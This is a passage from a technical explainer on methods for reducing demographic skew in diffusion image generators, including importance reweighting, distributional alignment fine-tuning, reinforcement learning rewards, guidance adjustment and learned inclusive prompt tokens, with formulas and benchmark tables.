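w_t(x_t) = d(x_t, t) / [1 − d(x_t, t)]

In a two-dimensional test with a 90/10 mixture, the estimation error across all noise levels was 39.1% of the error from using the noise-free ratio at every level.

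Replacing w(x₀) with w_t(x_t) in the loss is not enough, because the network would still learn the skewed distribution. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image x_t, and the network's best prediction is an average over all of them. Weighting each clean image by w(x₀) makes men count for more in that average, which changes the prediction. But w_t(x_t) is the same for every clean image that could have produced x_t, so it multiplies all of their errors equally and leaves the best prediction unchanged.

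Kim and colleagues solve this by also changing what the network has to predict. They write the loss in terms of the score, the gradient of the log-density, which points in the direction that makes a noisy image more probable. A network that predicts noise also gives the score, since the score is −ε_θ / √(1 − ᾱ_t). Their objective is

L = ½ ∫₀ᵀ E_{x₀∼bias} E_{x_t|x₀} [ λ(t) · w_t(x_t) · ‖s_θ(x_t, t) − ∇log p(x_t | x₀) − ∇log w_t(x_t)‖² ] dt

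- The integral and the two expectations mean that training draws images from the skewed set and adds noise at every level up to the maximum, T.
- λ(t) sets how much each noise level counts, as in ordinary diffusion training.
- w_t(x_t) gives more weight to noisy images that are more common in the balanced data.
- s_θ(x_t, t) is the network's predicted score.
- ∇log p(x_t | x₀) is the usual training target, which the program can calculate because it knows what noise it added.
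- ∇log w_t(x_t) is the score correction. It equals the balanced score minus the skewed score.

The usual training target equals the skewed score when averaged over the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x_t. Adding the correction ∇log w_t(x_t) to the target makes this average equal the balanced score. When the model predicts noise, the target changes from ε to ε − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇log w_t(x_t).

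A one-dimensional example shows the size of the correction. Suppose each image is a single number, with women clustered around −2 and men around 2, and each cluster has a variance of 1. At 0, halfway between the clusters, a set with 90% women has a score of 0.9 · (−2) + 0.1 · 2 = −1.6, which pushes the image toward the women's cluster. In a balanced set the score there is 0, so the correction is +1.6.

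Kim and colleagues tested the noise-dependent weights and the correction separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a reference set 5% as large as the skewed one. Training on all images equally gave an FID of 12.99. The weights alone gave 13.27, the correction alone 11.62, and both together 11.51. With a reference set of 25%, the correction alone did slightly better than the full method, at 5.43 against 5.59. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the correction, although the paper calls the method time-dependent importance reweighting.

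### Tests on small images

Kim and colleagues compared four ways of training on the same data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they built skewed sets of 10,000 images in which a few classes were much more common than the rest. For the FFHQ portraits, the skewed sets had 40,000 images, 80% or 90% of them showing women. For CelebA, they kept all 162,770 training images and the dataset's existing skew, with 46.5% showing women without black hair and 11.5% showing women with black hair. The FID compares 50,000 generated images with a large balanced set. Reference-set sizes are given as percentages of the skewed set's size.

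| Dataset and skew | Reference set | Reference set only | All images equally | One weight per image | Noise-dependent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 5% | 16.47 | 12.99 | 15.79 | 11.51 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 50% | 5.19 | 7.35 | 4.28 | 4.06 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven classes | 5% | 21.27 | 15.20 | 20.44 | 14.46 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven classes | 50% | 8.57 | 6.17 | 8.40 | 5.89 |
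| FFHQ, 80% women | 1.25% | 12.69 | 7.29 | 11.30 | 7.10 |
| FFHQ, 80% women | 12.5% | 6.22 | 4.88 | 5.50 | 4.49 |
| FFHQ, 90% women | 1.25% | 12.69 | 8.59 | 11.68 | 8.06 |
| FFHQ, 90% women | 12.5% | 6.22 | 5.75 | 5.60 | 4.83 |
| CelebA, original skew | 5% | 2.82 | 3.55 | 2.43 | 2.40 |

In the CelebA row, the model trained on all images equally did not use the reference set. The noise-dependent ratio gave the best FID in every experiment, while one weight per image was often worse than no weighting. With the smallest FFHQ reference set (500 portraits), FID improved by only 0.19 points over equal training on the 80% set. With 5,000 portraits, it improved by 0.92 points on the 90% set.

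FID combines demographic balance and image quality in one score, but the CelebA experiment also reports the shares of four groups, which should each be 25%. On average, the shares were off by 11.4 percentage points with equal training, 7.2 with one weight per image and 4.4 with the noise-dependent ratio, although the two weighting methods had almost the same FID. The model trained on the reference set alone came closest, at 3.9 points, but had a worse FID. Most of the remaining imbalance was in hair colour. With the noise-dependent ratio, 51.1% of the people were women but only 41.2% had black hair.

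The results may also be somewhat optimistic. Models trained on very little data began to overfit, so Kim and colleagues measured FID at intervals during training and kept the version with the best score. They calculated FID using a balanced set of at least 50,000 images. A developer with only 500 trusted portraits could not choose the best version this way.

### What the method requires

Someone has to collect the reference set and decide that its mix is right. Choi and colleagues concede that there may be no dataset free of bias, and suggest data from organisations that sample carefully, such as the World Bank. The classifier responds to every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the reference portraits come from a studio, the weights will favour images with studio lighting. If they are half women but nearly all white, the weights will balance gender and may make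 the racial skew worse.

Generated images are a poor substitute for real reference portraits. Kim and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for 500 photos of men and 500 of women. These images had an FID of 95.63 against the balanced FFHQ set, compared with 21.87 for the same number of images from the model trained on real reference portraits. They blame the higher FID on uncontrolled attributes such as age and race. Framing may also have contributed, because FFHQ portraits all have a similar crop.

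Large weights on a few images make training noisier. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is the number of equally weighted images that would give averages of similar precision. The 10,000 portraits in the 90/10 example are worth only 3,600 equally weighted ones. With a 99/1 split, each man would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be 396. Choi and colleagues saw no such problem in their own experiments, but their most extreme split was 90/10.

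One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power α below 1. With α = 0.5, the effective sample size in the 90/10 example rises to 8,000, but men then make up only 25% of the weighted data. Capping the weights at 1 also leaves men underrepresented, at 17%. *A Generative Framework for Causal Estimation via Importance-Weighted Diffusion Distillation* (2025), which uses weighted diffusion models to estimate the effects of treatments, notes that careless capping can remove the effect of the weights entirely. It avoids explicit weights by changing how often training draws each combination of variables, and proves that in its setting this makes the training updates no noisier than weighting does. For portraits, this would mean drawing the 1,000 men more often, but the model would still see only those 1,000 men. Choi and colleagues also raise a concern about variety, because their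 additional images of an underrepresented group come from a model that learned from few examples of it and so may vary less in other ways.

Kim and colleagues limit the weights by treating the training data as an equal mixture of the balanced reference set and the skewed set. The ratio of the balanced data's density to the mixture's is 2d(x_t, t), which can't exceed 2. In the 90/10 example, men get a weight of 1.67 and women 0.71. But the formula assumes that half of the training images come from the reference set, so with 500 reference images and 10,000 skewed ones, each reference image would have to appear 20 times as often as each skewed one. This repetition may make the model more likely to memorise the reference images.

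Reweighting also changes the base model's weights. Choi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues trained their generators from scratch, which is feasible for faces 64 pixels wide but takes a great deal of computing for a large text-to-image model. The noise-dependent method took about 31% longer per training batch than using one weight per image, and training its classifier took half an hour on a single consumer graphics card. It did not slow generation. A different target distribution requires a new reference set, a new classifier and more training. Methods that need the training data or the model's parameters are also hard to apply to closed systems, as Kim and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on CLIP-guided debiasing.

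A developer could instead apply the density ratio during generation and leave the base model unchanged. In the 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding the score correction at every step. At the best strength, the FID was 12.15, compared with 11.51 for the trained version, and generating 50,000 images took 20.85 minutes instead of 7.5. *Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models* (2025) also applies weights during generation. In a test with ten classes, it reduced the variance of the class shares from 0.001 to 0.00019, so the typical deviation from the average share fell from about 3.2 percentage points to 1.4.

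### Captions and large models

The experiments on CIFAR, FFHQ and CelebA used no prompts. A text-to-image model needs weights that depend on the caption, because demographic groups can be equal in number overall but still skewed within an occupation. The ratio becomes p_ref(x | y) / p_bias(x | y), where y is an occupation or other subject, and the reference set has to cover every y that the developer wants to balance.

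*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) uses a related weight that needs no separate reference set. The weight is the overall probability of one variable divided by its probability given another, which removes the statistical link between the two. If women make up 30% of all people in a dataset but 10% of its doctors, female doctors would get a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 and male doctors a weight of 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78. Women would then make up 30% of doctors in the weighted data, which matches the dataset's overall mix rather than an even split. The weighting would have to exclude captions such as "a female doctor", where the link between word and gender is correct. The paper tested its methods on synthetic datasets of 5,000 samples each, not on images of people.

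Kim and colleagues tried their 2024 method on Stable Diffusion for the single prompt "nurse". In their published examples, the original model drew only women. After they fine-tuned it with about 50 reference images, using a technique designed to teach a generator a new subject from a few photos, it produced a male nurse. They published no counts, so the test shows that the loss can run on a large model, but not how well it balances the output.

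OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2 remains the strongest evidence that weights can be estimated for hundreds of millions of captioned images, although the weights were meant to reproduce the mix in the original web data, not an even one. For the next version, OpenAI also changed its filters. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to users' prompts.

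## Fine-tuning model weights toward a target distribution

Reweighting needs real photographs with the right demographic mix. A developer who has only a finished generator can instead train on its output by generating a batch of images for a prompt, measuring their demographic mix, and adjusting the weights to bring the mix closer to the target distribution. Shen and colleagues presented such a method for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The method changes the model's weights, except in one variant that trains only prompt tokens.

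A target such as "half women" describes a batch, but training needs an error for each image. If 20 of 24 generated doctors are men, the batch is skewed, even though no individual image is wrong. The distributional alignment loss provides an error for each image by assigning every image in each new batch a target gender, man or woman.

### Assigning a category to each image

Training begins with the current model generating N images from one prompt. A face detector crops the largest face in each image, and an attribute classifier h returns a list of probabilities p⁽ⁱ⁾ for image i, one per category for K categories. The program then draws N categories at random from the target distribution. For a 50/50 target, this is like tossing a coin N times. Each draw becomes a vector u with a 1 for its category and 0 for the others.

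Next, the program pairs each image with one of the drawn categories, choosing the pairing σ with the smallest total distance:

σ* = argmin_σ Σᵢ ‖p⁽ⁱ⁾ − u^(σᵢ)‖₂

This is an optimal transport problem, because the solution turns one collection into another with the least total change. With two categories it is easy to solve: if the draw contains three "male" targets, they go to the three images with the highest male probabilities.

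One random draw could be lopsided, so the program averages over all possible draws:

q⁽ⁱ⁾ = E[u^(σ*ᵢ)]

The entries of q⁽ⁱ⁾ give the probability that image i receives each category. The program can calculate them exactly when there are few categories, and otherwise estimates them from many random draws. The most probable category becomes the image's target, y⁽ⁱ⁾, and its probability becomes the confidence, c⁽ⁱ⁾. The loss is then

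L_align = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[c⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ C] · (−ln p⁽ⁱ⁾_y)

The bracketed term is 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold C and 0 otherwise, so it drops images with an uncertain target. The logarithm is the cross-entropy, which is close to 0 when the classifier already gives the target category a high probability and grows as that probability falls.

Suppose a batch has four images with male probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, and the target is 50/50. If a fair coin toss assigns "male" or "female" to each of four images, the probability of at least one "male" is 15/16, at least two is 11/16, at least three is 5/16, and all four is 1/16.

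| Male probability | "Male" draws needed for a male target | Probability of a male target | Target at C = 0.8 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | At least 1 | 15/16 | Male | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | At least 2 | 11/16 | None | Not counted |
| 0.80 | At least 3 | 5/16 | None | Not counted |
| 0.55 | All 4 | 1/16 | Female | 0.80 |

The classifier classifies all four images as male, and the loss is (0.05 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.21. The image with a male probability of 0.55 contributes nearly all of the loss, so training mostly changes the person who was already closest to being classified as female.

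Shen and colleagues decided against a simpler design that would fix the targets at two men and two women. That design would give the images at 0.90 and 0.80 opposite targets at full strength, although their classifier scores are close. It would also require exact balance in every batch, which even a balanced model often doesn't produce.

The threshold allows for this kind of chance variation in the loss. For gender, Shen and colleagues used batches of 24 and a threshold of 0.8. The same coin-toss calculation then assigns the target "male" to the ten images with the highest male probabilities, "female" to the ten with the lowest, and no target to the four in between. If a batch has 10 to 14 clearly male faces, therefore, no face has to change category. A perfectly balanced model would produce such a batch about 69% of the time.

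### Keeping the rest of the picture

With L_align alone, a distorted face would be as good as a natural one if the classifier put it in the right category. Shen and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model. For each image x⁽ⁱ⁾, the copy generates a counterpart o⁽ⁱ⁾ from the same prompt and starting noise, and a second loss penalises differences between the two:

L_img = (1/N) Σᵢ { [1 − cos(CLIP(x⁽ⁱ⁾), CLIP(o⁽ⁱ⁾))] + [1 − cos(DINO(x⁽ⁱ⁾), DINO(o⁽ⁱ⁾))] }

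The two networks capture different kinds of similarity, but Shen and colleagues caution that either may have biases of its own.

This loss conflicts with L_align whenever a person has to change category, so its weight λ_img is lower for those images, especially in the face region.

| Weight of L_img | Gender experiment | Race experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original already in its target category | 8 | 6 |
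| Original in another category, outside the face | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Original in another category, face region | 0.32 | 1.08 |

Such a low weight on the face leaves room for unrealistic changes. A third loss compares the generated face with a collection of real ones, using a face-recognition network, emb, that turns each face into a vector:

L_face = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − max_F cos(emb(face⁽ⁱ⁾), emb(F))]

F runs over real photos, from CelebA in the gender experiment and FairFace in the race experiment. (The paper prints "min" where this formula has "max", but its text describes the closest real face.) The total loss is

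L = L_align + λ_img · L_img + λ_face · L_face

where λ_face is 1 for gender and 0.1 for race. If the detector finds no face, only L_img applies, so the program pulls the image back toward the original.

### Why the exact gradient fails

Ordinary diffusion training adds noise to a photo and scores a single noise prediction, without running the sampler. L_align is computed on a finished image, so training has to run every denoising step and then work backward to find how each weight affected the result. Shen and colleagues call this direct fine-tuning. They first tried it with the exact gradient on an easier task, optimising prompt vectors so that the output would resemble one fixed image, but the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations.

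The formula for the gradient shows what went wrong. If z₀ is the finished image in compressed form and θ the U-Net's weights,

dz₀/dθ = −Σ_t A_t · B_t · ∂ε⁽ᵗ⁾/∂θ

A_t = β_t / [√ᾱ_t · √(1 − ᾱ_t)]

B_t = Π_{s<t} [I − (β_s / √(1 − ᾱ_s)) · ∂ε⁽ˢ⁾/∂z_s]

- ∂ε⁽ᵗ⁾/∂θ describes how the noise prediction at step t responds to a change in the weights.
- A_t is how much that prediction counts in the finished image. It depends on β_t, the variance of the noise that the schedule adds at step t.
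- B_t holds the indirect effects. A different prediction at step t changes the U-Net's input at all the remaining steps, which changes those predictions as well.

Sampling runs from t = 1000 down to 1, so for the noisiest steps B_t is a product of hundreds of matrices. If each matrix enlarged a change by 10%, 19 of them would enlarge it sixfold and 999 would enlarge it by a factor of about 10⁴¹. The noisiest steps then dominate the gradient, which varies wildly from one image to the next. Shen and colleagues checked this by estimating the size of the terms at different steps, using random numbers in place of the loss. Both the size and the variance exploded as t approached 1000, but not when they left out B_t.

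Their adjusted gradient replaces B_t with the identity matrix and A_t with 1:

(dz₀/dθ)_adjusted = −Σ_t ∂ε⁽ᵗ⁾/∂θ

The code blocks the gradient at the U-Net's image input, so it treats each z_t as fixed rather than as a result of earlier predictions. It also rescales the gradients so that every denoising step counts equally. Both changes affect only the backward pass, so the image generation process stays the same.

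The adjusted gradient is not the true gradient of the loss, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that it leads to an improvement, so the evidence for it is experimental. In the fixed-image test, removing B_t was enough to make the loss fall, and setting A_t to 1 made training steadier. Training also uses a lot of memory because the program has to retrace every step. To reduce this, Shen and colleagues stored numbers at half precision, recomputed intermediate results instead of saving them, and used a sampler that needs only about 20 steps. They varied the number of steps randomly between 19 and 23 so that the model wouldn't adapt to one number.

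### Results on gender and race

Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations with the prompt "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person" and tested on 50 others. In the main experiments, they trained a LoRA correction of rank 50 (the number of columns in B and rows in A) on the text encoder and left the U-Net unchanged. They trained the gender model for 10,000 iterations and the race model for 12,000, each taking about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 graphics cards. They saved the model every 200 iterations and reported the best version. For race, they merged FairFace's categories into four: Asian, Black, Indian, and a combined group of white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. They measured the results with separately trained classifiers.

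The comparison includes four lighter methods. Ethical Intervention adds a sentence to the prompt, such as one saying that anyone can be a lawyer regardless of gender. DebiasVL removes gender or race directions from the text vectors, and Concept Algebra removes them from the noise predictor's output. Unified Concept Editing rewrites some attention weights directly. The table gives each method's mean pairwise gap on the attribute it was set to balance, and the similarity of its images to the originals.

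| Method | Gender gap | CLIP-I, gender | Race gap | CLIP-I, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | – | 0.42 | – |
| DebiasVL | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Ethical Intervention | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.47 | 0.84 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Distributional alignment | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

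A gender gap of 0.67 means that the majority gender makes up, on average, about 84% of the images for an occupation, and a gap of 0.23 means about 62%. Chance explains part of the remaining gap, since it alone produces a gap of about 0.10 for gender and 0.06 for race. Similarity to the prompt, measured by CLIP-T, stayed at 0.39 in both experiments.

None of the lighter methods in the table comes close to fine-tuning on either attribute, and debiasVL made the gender skew worse. The lighter methods also use far less compute. Ethical Intervention adds a sentence of text and needs no training, while fine-tuning took 384 GPU-hours. But more compute probably wouldn't help Ethical Intervention, because it has no way of measuring the mix it produces. Fine-tuning with the alignment loss measures the mix in every batch and keeps correcting it.

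Shen and colleagues found that balancing one attribute did not reduce the gap in the other. Training on gender raised the race gap from 0.42 to 0.44, and training on race raised the gender gap from 0.67 to 0.74. They also trained on gender and race together, and on a target of 25% older people.

### Which component to train

The loss doesn't depend on which part of the generator is trainable, so Shen and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with four choices.

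| Trained component | Gender gap | CLIP-I | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five soft tokens before the prompt | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder (LoRA) | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net (LoRA) | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net (LoRA) | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Soft tokens are learned prompt vectors. The intervention uses five of them, each with 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for a total of 3,840 numbers, and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. With the same five tokens before every prompt, the model generates men in some images and women in others, depending on the starting noise.

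The first three gender gaps are too close to rank. The standard deviation across the 50 test occupations is between 0.14 and 0.19, so the standard error of each average is 0.02 to 0.03. Training the text encoder and U-Net together seems to give better balance, but training the U-Net, with or without the text encoder, can fool the classifier. Training the five tokens changes the rest of the image more than any other choice. Shen and colleagues used the text encoder for their main results because it avoids the worst of both problems.

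A few token vectors at the input removed most of the gender gap, so the U-Net can already draw female electricians and male secretaries when its conditioning changes slightly. This doesn't show that the text encoder causes the skew, because a change at the input could also compensate for a bias later in the model.

### Rewarding a balanced batch

Reinforcement learning avoids the exploding gradient altogether. It treats each denoising step as a random choice and makes the choices that led to a high reward more likely:

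∇J = E[ r · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, y) ]

Here r is the reward for the finished image and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to each denoising step. The formula does not include the derivative of r, so the reward can come from any classifier, including one that only outputs a label.

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, used this to balance skin tone in Stable Diffusion 2. Most of the team worked at Pinterest. They took 240 million pictures of people from the site, had a captioning model describe them, and removed captions that mentioned race or ethnicity. Training used only the captions. In each iteration the model generated 16 images for each of 128 captions, and a classifier sorted each group of 16 into four skin tones. The reward was the negative of

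√( Σ_a (share_a − 1/4)² )

which is the fairness discrepancy with counted labels. The best possible reward requires four images of each tone.

On portraits of 100 occupations, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 0.556 to 0.453. If one skin tone dominated and the other three were equally common, the dominant tone would have fallen from 73% to 64% of the images, and the mean pairwise gap from 0.32 to 0.26. Shen and colleagues reduced their race gap from 0.42 to 0.12. The attributes and models differ, but the improvement from reinforcement learning looks much smaller, even though the experiments ran on 128 A100 cards. RAFT, a simpler method that repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own highest-scoring images, nearly matched reinforcement learning with a score of 0.464.

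One likely reason is that all 16 images share a reward. If 15 of them have light skin, the sixteenth gets the same low reward, and nothing indicates which images should have been different. The distributional alignment loss instead gives each image its own target. The shared reward is also noisy, since 16 images from a perfectly balanced model would still have an average score of about 0.20.

Newer reinforcement learning methods for image generators would need a different reward. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that work on these methods has grown rapidly since mid-2025, mostly following a method called Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO's central formula, given in *CANDOR* (2026), takes each image's reward and subtracts the average reward of all images generated for the same prompt. If those images share one reward, the result is zero for every image and the model learns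 nothing. Zhang and colleagues didn't have this problem because they subtracted the average across all the prompts in a training batch. A developer using Flow-GRPO would have to reward images individually, for example by giving higher rewards to images of people from underrepresented groups.

The Pinterest experiments also measured skin tone in a model trained instead on ImageReward, an automated score that predicts which images people prefer. The table averages each measure over several test sets.

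| Training reward | Human preference (higher is better) | Object detection (higher is better) | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 2) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Human preference | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Skin-tone diversity | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| Human preference, object detection and skin tone | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training for human preference made the skin-tone skew worse, and training for skin tone alone made the images less appealing. Training with all the rewards together kept most of the improvement in both skin-tone balance and appeal. A developer tuning a generator to produce more appealing images therefore has good reason to include the demographic target in the same training run.

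### Staying close to the original model

Shen and colleagues keep each new image similar to its original counterpart, even when the person has to change. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, compare whole distributions instead. They look for the model that meets the target while staying as close as possible to the base model in KL divergence. One of their two losses is

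L = ‖E[h(x)] − h*‖² + λ · KL(p_θ ‖ p_base)

where h(x) marks the category of an image, h* is the vector of target shares, and λ sets how strongly the training resists other changes.

Without limits on what the network can represent, the ideal solution is

p*(x) ∝ p_base(x) · exp(α · h(x))

which only changes how often each category appears. Take a generator that draws women in 10% of its images of engineers, with a target of 50% and h(x) = 1 for a woman. Then α = ln 9, every image of a woman becomes 5 times as likely, and every image of a man 0.556 times as likely. These are the weights that an ideal classifier would give to a 90/10 training set in importance reweighting. The two approaches aim for the same distribution, but fine-tuning reaches it without a reference set.

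The loss also handles chance variation differently from a confidence threshold. Even when a model is balanced, the share of women in a batch of 24 images will vary around 50% by chance, with an average squared error of 0.0104. Smith and colleagues estimate this error from the batch and subtract it, so on average a balanced model gets no penalty.

The classifier can be any program that returns a label, but the method must calculate the probability the model assigns to its own output. For a diffusion model, this is the probability of the whole denoising path. The tests covered proteins, children's stories and animal pictures, not human faces. The image model was a normalizing flow rather than a diffusion model. Before fine-tuning, lions made up 36% of its pictures of six wild species, and foxes and wolves combined made up under 7%. Fine-tuning reduced the total variation distance from an even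 mix (half the sum of the absolute differences in share) from 0.306 to 0.101, but FID against a balanced reference set worsened from 15.9 to 21.0. About 8% of the pictures showed animals from outside the wildlife class, and some blended several species. Blending is a plausible risk for faces too, since Shen and colleagues saw more images with mixed male and female features when they extended their training to sports and other subjects.

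### Adjusting guidance for one prompt

Another approach needs much less compute. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and searches for suitable guidance settings. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (He, Xue et al., 2024) uses a procedure called iterative distribution alignment, which builds on a safety technique that steers generation away from a text description. The procedure combines the categories' text vectors, gᵢ, into a single direction to avoid, u = Σᵢ aᵢgᵢ, and searches for the coefficients aᵢ that balance the output.

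The search starts with all weights at zero. The program generates 100 images, classifies the faces with CLIP and calculates each category's share, sᵢ. It then updates the weights:

aᵢ ← aᵢ + α · (sᵢ − 1/n)

Here n is the number of categories and α is the step size, which is 1 for the first update. Categories with more than their equal share get a positive weight, so guidance pushes the images away from them. Initially, 74% of Stable Diffusion's images of a generic person showed men, so the first weights were 0.24 for "male" and −0.24 for "female". Men appeared in 48% of the next 100 images, and in 49% after another update.

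He and colleagues also tested six occupations.

| Occupation | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 64% |
| Politician | 90% | 65% |
| Professor | 100% | 57% |
| Cashier | 33% | 49% |
| Housekeeper | 2% | 46% |
| Teacher | 20% | 45% |

The reported scores probably overstate how balanced the generator's output is. For six skin types, the KL divergence from an even mix fell from 0.238 to 0.003, but samples of 100 independent images from a perfectly even generator would average about 0.025. The procedure keeps updating until the current images look balanced, so it can stop on a batch that is balanced by chance. A fresh sample generated with the same settings would be a better test. Image quality declined slightly, with FID rising from 14.43 to 15.21 on general captions.

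The researchers first tried reinforcement learning on the same weights. Runs of up to 50 iterations on the real generator barely changed the demographic mix, so they switched to a small simulated generator, where KL divergence fell only from about 0.24 to 0.16 after more than 50,000 iterations. Reinforcement learning had to arrive at larger weights for overrepresented groups by trial and error, whereas the update rule has this built in.

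Iterative distribution alignment takes about 5 to 20 minutes per prompt on one A100, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the prompt changes. Covering 1,000 occupations would take roughly 80 to 330 GPU-hours, compared with the 384 that Shen and colleagues needed. Their fine-tuned model reduced demographic skew even for occupations it hadn't been trained on.

### Fine-tuning on synthetic images

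A developer can also keep the ordinary denoising loss and change the training images. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, by Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at the AI company Runway (2023), describes fine-tuning a text-to-image model on images generated from a large set of prompts that combined ethnicities, genders, professions and age groups. They call this diversity fine-tuning, or DFT, which Shen and colleagues use to mean direct fine-tuning. They report that their group fairness metric improved by 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender. These are relative improvements, so they don't show how close the output came to an even mix.

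Fine-tuning on a balanced set of generated images needs no gradient through the sampler and no classifier during training. The developer controls the mix by choosing how many images of each group to generate. Some captions must leave out the attribute for the method to change the response to "a doctor", because a picture captioned "a Black female doctor" mainly teaches the model what the extra words mean. Park and colleagues found that adding one attribute to a prompt often makes the others more uniform, so the generator's stereotypes can also enter the training set.

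A developer can't tell whether a balanced training set has produced a balanced model without checking the model's output, because guidance at generation time can bring back some of the skew. The distributional alignment loss is computed on the finished images, so fine-tuning with it also corrects for the sampler's effects, at least at the settings used in training.

### Cheaper losses and frozen models

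Later methods have mostly tried to keep the target distribution while avoiding the cost of generating whole batches and tracing the gradient back through the sampler. *LightFair* also trains a LoRA correction on the text encoder, but its loss never looks at newly generated images. For "doctor", the program first averages the CLIP vectors of generated images of male doctors, and does the same for female doctors. Training then moves the text vector for "doctor" until it is equally far from the two averages. The loss is the standard deviation of the distances,

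ℓ = √[ (1/K) Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² ]

where dᵢ is the cosine distance to the average for category i and d̄ is the mean distance. One additional term balances how well the images of each group match their own prompts, and another keeps the text vector close to the images overall.

The paper uses equal distance as a substitute for equal frequency and proves that the two are equivalent under certain assumptions. Across 80 occupations, it finds that a larger difference in distance was associated with a stronger gender skew. The assumptions evidently don't hold exactly, since the paper's imbalance score for gender on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.30 rather than to zero.

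*LightFair* applies the new text encoder only after the first quarter of the denoising schedule, because switching earlier added irrelevant objects to some images. It reports a quarter of the training burden of existing methods and a better race score than the method from Shen and colleagues, 0.18 against 0.20. The difference in race scores is within the variation between repeated runs, so the saving in computation is the stronger result. The paper also reports that the older method widened the quality difference between men and women from 1.90 to 2.31, but that increase is smaller than the 0.67 variation in the unmodified model's score.

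*AutoDebias* (2025) keeps an image-based loss and uses CLIP to classify the generated images. Its training alternates between steps that push CLIP's classifications toward the desired categories and reconstruction steps that preserve the model's general abilities. Using CLIP removes the need to train a classifier for each attribute, but CLIP's own associations then influence which images count as balanced.

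Two papers aim to match a target distribution without training the generator. *Debias Anything* (2026) connects a frozen diffusion model to a pretrained vision-language model through a small trained adapter. Pairs of text prompts define each attribute, so a developer can add a new one without labelled faces. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) works only with finished outputs, so it could suit commercial generators whose weights and prompt vectors developers can't access.

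## Learning inclusive prompt tokens from reference images

Naming each group in an equal share of prompts works almost perfectly for gender but badly for attributes that are hard to put into words. Zhang and colleagues developed ITI-GEN (inclusive text-to-image generation) for such attributes and presented it in 2023 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. It replaces the words for these attributes with vectors learned from photographs and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

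### Attributes that words describe badly

Skin tone varies continuously, though researchers often sort it into six types. Everyday English has few words for the steps between "light" and "dark", but photographs of each type show the difference directly.

Negation causes a different problem. Given "a headshot of a person", Stable Diffusion puts eyeglasses on about 8% of the people it draws. Adding "without eyeglasses" puts them on nearly everyone, because the prompt now contains the word "eyeglasses". In *Fair Queue*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) generated 500 images with each wording. Asking for eyeglasses worked 97.4% of the time, asking for none worked 2.4% of the time, and asking for a person without grey hair worked 22.4% of the time. Gender and age, where each category has its own word, came out right at least 97.8% of the time.

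Newer models have the same weakness. Teo and colleagues measured a fairness discrepancy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.71, for eyeglasses when they prompted Stable Diffusion 3 with plain words.

### Three vectors per category

A text encoder starts by looking up a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. ITI-GEN places three more vectors after the user's prompt. If T stands for the prompt's own vectors and S_k for the three learned ones that represent category k, the new prompt is

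P_k = [T; S_k]

where the semicolon means that one list follows the other. With 768 numbers per vector, an attribute with two categories needs 4,608 numbers. To combine several attributes, ITI-GEN adds their vectors together.

The inclusive tokens for "woman" should produce a woman every time. Balance comes from using each set equally often, so the share of images showing category a is

share(a) = Σ_k π_k · P(a | P_k)

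where π_k is the fraction of images generated with token set k. If the "woman" tokens produce women 98% of the time and the "man" tokens produce women 4% of the time, equal use gives 51% women. An operator who wants a different target distribution changes π_k and doesn't need to retrain.

Opposite errors also cancel in the formula. If both sets produced the wrong gender 20% of the time, the overall mix would still be 50/50 and the KL divergence would be zero. The score can therefore be low even if the sets of tokens don't reliably produce their own categories.

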